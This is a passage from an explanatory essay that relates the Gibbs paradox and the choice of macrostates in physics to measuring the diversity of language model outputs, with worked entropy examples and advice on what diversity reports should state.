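Grad reaches the same view by a different route and adds the option of giving every particle a permanent label. Even mixing a gas with itself then raises the entropy by 2N*k* ln 2, because we no longer know which half each labelled particle is in. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, agree that the paradox goes away once physicists accept that a system has many entropies.

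Many textbooks instead credit quantum mechanics, in which identical particles are indistinguishable in principle. Jaynes accepted this explanation in 1965 but later regretted teaching it. Grad objects that the explanation cannot cover a cloud of stars, which an astronomer may choose to treat as identical even though they are distinguishable.

Physicists still debate the Gibbs paradox. In *Comment on “The Gibbs paradox and the distinguishability of identical particles”*, Corti argues that thermodynamics does not require the entropy of mixing identical gases to be zero, and that the zero value comes from an implicit assumption. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) treats entropy as information and finds no paradox as long as all microstates remain equally probable.

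### Mixing replies instead of gases

Pooling equal numbers of replies from two models is an exact counterpart to the mixing experiment. The pool's entropy is 1 bit higher than the average entropy of the two models if they share no outcomes, and equal to it if they have the same distribution. Likewise, mixing two different gases of N particles each raises the entropy by 2N*k* ln 2, which is *k* ln 2, or 1 bit, per particle, while mixing identical gases leaves it unchanged.

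If one model always replies "Paris" and the other always replies "It's Paris", pooling their replies adds 1 bit of entropy when each string counts separately and nothing when replies are grouped by meaning. Over strings, pooling would also add 1 bit if the second model always replied "Madrid". Measures based on degrees of similarity allow values between 0 and 1 bit. With the Vendi Score, pooling two replies with a similarity of 0.9 adds only 0.29 bits.

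Under Jaynes's rule for gases, two outcomes belong in separate groups if someone is going to do something that depends on the difference. The same rule works for text, because people use a language model's replies in ways that may or may not depend on a given difference. A majority vote over final answers comes out the same whether the pool contains one wording or fifty, so the bit of entropy from distinguishing "Paris" from "It's Paris" doesn't affect the vote, but it is the only bit that matters to an editor choosing a phrasing.

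Grad also tells physicists to distinguish a change in entropy that comes from a new definition from one that comes from a physical process. The same distinction applies to text. If a laboratory replaces its language model judge halfway through a training run, it changes the definition, and the measured entropy may change even if the replies of the model being trained do not.

He also warns against comparing entropies whose descriptions cannot be ordered from coarse to fine. Strings, meanings and stances can be ordered this way if each string has one meaning and each meaning belongs to one stance. Groupings of answers by length and by the city they name cannot be ordered, because each separates answers that the other merges. If ten answers have an entropy of 0.88 bits by length and 0.72 bits by city, it would be wrong to conclude that the model is more uncertain about length than about the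 city.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

The most important difference is that moving the boundaries between macrostates barely changes the entropy of a large gas at equilibrium, because the total is so large, while regrouping a language model's outputs can change their entropy by a large fraction. In a gas of N particles, according to Goldstein and colleagues, the share of the available volume outside the equilibrium macrostate is about 10^(−cN), where c is a positive constant. That is why Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy agree so closely at equilibrium. Even halving the equilibrium macrostate would lower its entropy by only 0.69*k*, while the total grows in proportion to N. By contrast, a prompt with four equally likely meanings has an entropy of 2 bits, and merging the meanings in pairs reduces it to 1 bit.

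Long outputs resemble large physical systems in that their string entropy can reach thousands of nats, but nearly all of that entropy comes from the wording and the details of the reasoning. The final answers, stances or plots that people care about are few, so the choice of grouping has its largest relative effect on the entropies they most want to measure reliably.

Physics also provides a way to measure the size of a macrostate. Volume in the space of positions and momenta is a natural choice because the laws of mechanics preserve it. No comparable law justifies counting the strings with a given meaning, and the count depends on the length limit and on whether misspelt, repetitive or clumsy strings are included. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, allowing one more token multiplies the number of possible strings by about 50,000, which adds 15.6 bits to the logarithm of that number.

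This can change which of two models looks more diverse. Suppose two models choose between the same two meanings, each with eight possible wordings. One gives the first meaning 90% of the time, and the other gives the second 90% of the time. Both have an observational entropy of 3.47 bits. If a longer length limit lets the second meaning have 512 wordings, the values become 4.07 and 8.87 bits, although neither model's behaviour has changed. Entropies over strings or meanings avoid this problem because they use the model's probabilities without counting unused wordings.

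Text also has no laws of motion. A physicist who leaves out an important variable may see the second law fail, as with the dense gas and the whifnium piston. No similar law constrains a language model during training, so a poor grouping can produce plausible numbers indefinitely. The closest test is whether a measure predicts something of interest, such as wrong answers or the gain from repeated sampling.

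Goldstein and Lebowitz's test does give an answer in one case, when the goal is to predict the next training step. Tokens are then a sensible level to use, even though they are a poor guide to the variety of ideas. Cui and colleagues approximated the change in token-level entropy during reinforcement learning from the tokens' probabilities and advantages. The distribution over meanings would not be enough for this prediction, because two models can express the same meanings through different tokens and so receive different updates.

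Finally, Boltzmann entropy may be the better thermodynamic quantity, but the objection about the heater does not make it the better measure of diversity. A room has one actual entropy, so averaging over two possible rooms gives the wrong value, but a researcher who studies a model's diversity wants to know about the whole distribution. If half of a model's replies support closing the main street and half oppose it, a stance entropy of 1 bit correctly describes the model, even though each reply takes only one side.

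### Matching the grouping to the purpose

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. It bases *functional diversity* on whether a user would see two responses as meaningfully different, and sorts tasks into eight categories, each with its own type of functional diversity. In some categories, responses should be alike. Which parts should stay the same depends partly on how far a response can be verified automatically. According to the paper, common measures based on vocabulary or embeddings will probably miss functional diversity.

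The table matches five purposes to groupings.

| Purpose | Two outputs count as the same if they | Desirable entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting uncertain answers | state the same fact in reply to the question | low, if the answer is correct |
| Exploration during training | use the same strategy to solve the problem | high among correct outputs |
| Contested questions | take the same stance | high enough to include the main views |
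| Fiction | have the same plot or central idea | high |
| Training stability | continue the same text with the same token | neither close to zero nor very high |

For uncertain answers, the comparison rule should consider only the fact in question. The precision needed depends on the user. The year may be enough for one reader, while someone checking a contract needs the full date.

Measuring exploration requires a finer grouping than final answers, because correct solutions to a mathematical problem usually end in the same answer. A developer may want answer entropy to fall and strategy entropy to rise in the same training run, and a single diversity score cannot show both changes. Someone also has to decide what makes a strategy distinct. A teacher counts factoring and the quadratic formula as two strategies for solving an equation, but a researcher interested in new ideas might count both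 as routine algebra.

On contested questions, grouping answers by stance alone may be too coarse. A model that gives one argument for each side has the same stance entropy as a model that gives ten for each, so a researcher can also report the entropy of the reasons within each stance. Stance entropy is highest when answers are split evenly between the sides, so maximising it would misrepresent a question on which the evidence or informed opinion strongly favours one side.

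A fine grouping can make a model's fiction seem more varied than it is. Suppose eight stories about a lighthouse all have the keeper rescue a sailor who turns out to be his brother, but each gives the keeper a different name. Grouping the stories by the keeper's name gives an entropy of 3 bits, while grouping them by plot gives zero. For poems, however, the wording is much of what readers value, so grouping by theme alone would ignore variety they want.

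The case for token-level entropy is clearest when monitoring training stability, because the measure takes little compute and responds directly to each update. Whether two tokens lead to the same idea matters much less for that purpose. It is a mistake to present a number chosen for monitoring as a measure of creativity or range of opinion.

### What a report of diversity needs to state

A claim that training reduced diversity by 30% cannot be checked or compared unless the report states:

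- the *outcome set*: tokens, strings, meanings, strategies, stances or answers, and whether wrong, incomplete or refused outputs are included
- the *comparison rule*: how the researchers decided that two outputs were the same, including any judge's instructions and its accuracy on each model's outputs
- the *decoding settings*: temperature, top-p and length limit
- the *estimator*: frequencies or model probabilities, any correction for unseen outcomes, and how the results were averaged
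- the *sample size*: outputs per prompt and number of prompts.

Researchers can report all of this in a few sentences. For the street-closure question, they might write: "We drew 32 replies to each of 200 versions of the prompt, at temperature 1 without top-p and with a limit of 500 tokens. A language model judge labelled each reply as for, against or neutral, and agreed with human readers on 94% of replies from before training and 93% from after it. We calculated the entropy in bits from the frequencies of the three labels and averaged it over the prompts."

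Reporting several groupings makes a general claim stronger. If variety falls whether outputs are grouped by string, meaning or stance, nobody can attribute the result to one convenient definition. If the results differ, they show whether the change is in the wording, the reasons or the conclusions.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they depend on the same data. For example, the Vendi Score and average embedding distance will both be wrong if the embeddings are wrong. Even accurate measures at two levels of grouping do not determine the diversity at levels between them, as the following example shows.

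| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's replies | two stances, one meaning each, eight wordings per meaning | one stance, four meanings, one wording per meaning |
| String entropy | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Meaning entropy | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Stance entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The options in each row are equally likely. Strings and stances became less varied, but the model now expresses twice as many meanings. A researcher who measured only strings and stances, the finest and coarsest levels, would miss this increase.

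### Choosing the grouping in advance

One objection to matching measures to purposes is that it lets researchers pick the result they like. In the earlier example with 32 strings, a developer could truthfully report that training had doubled the model's diversity, and a critic could truthfully report that training had halved it.

Chance makes the problem worse. If a researcher tests five measures that have not really changed, and each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive is about 23% when the errors are independent. The researcher can also vary the threshold, similarity width and entropy order, so a determined search will usually find a favourable result.

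The usual remedy is to choose the purpose, the grouping and the main measure before looking at the results. Jaynes likewise asks physicists to keep to the variables they chose at the start, because the second law holds only if they do.

Committing to a measure in advance prevents researchers from changing it after seeing the result, but does not make it suitable. A developer whose training method directly keeps token-level entropy high can promise to report token-level entropy without risking a poor result. The stated purpose therefore has to justify the grouping, which users or outside evaluators may be better placed than the developer to choose.

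A fixed choice of grouping can also turn out to be mistaken. For example, readers may find that a rule for grouping plots merges stories they consider quite different. The researchers should then correct the rule, apply the new version to the outputs from both before and after training, and report the old result beside the new one. This is easier with text than in physics, where nobody can store the exact microstate of a gas and return to it later. Researchers can publish every sampled reply, so a reader who disagrees with the grouping can apply another one to the same data.
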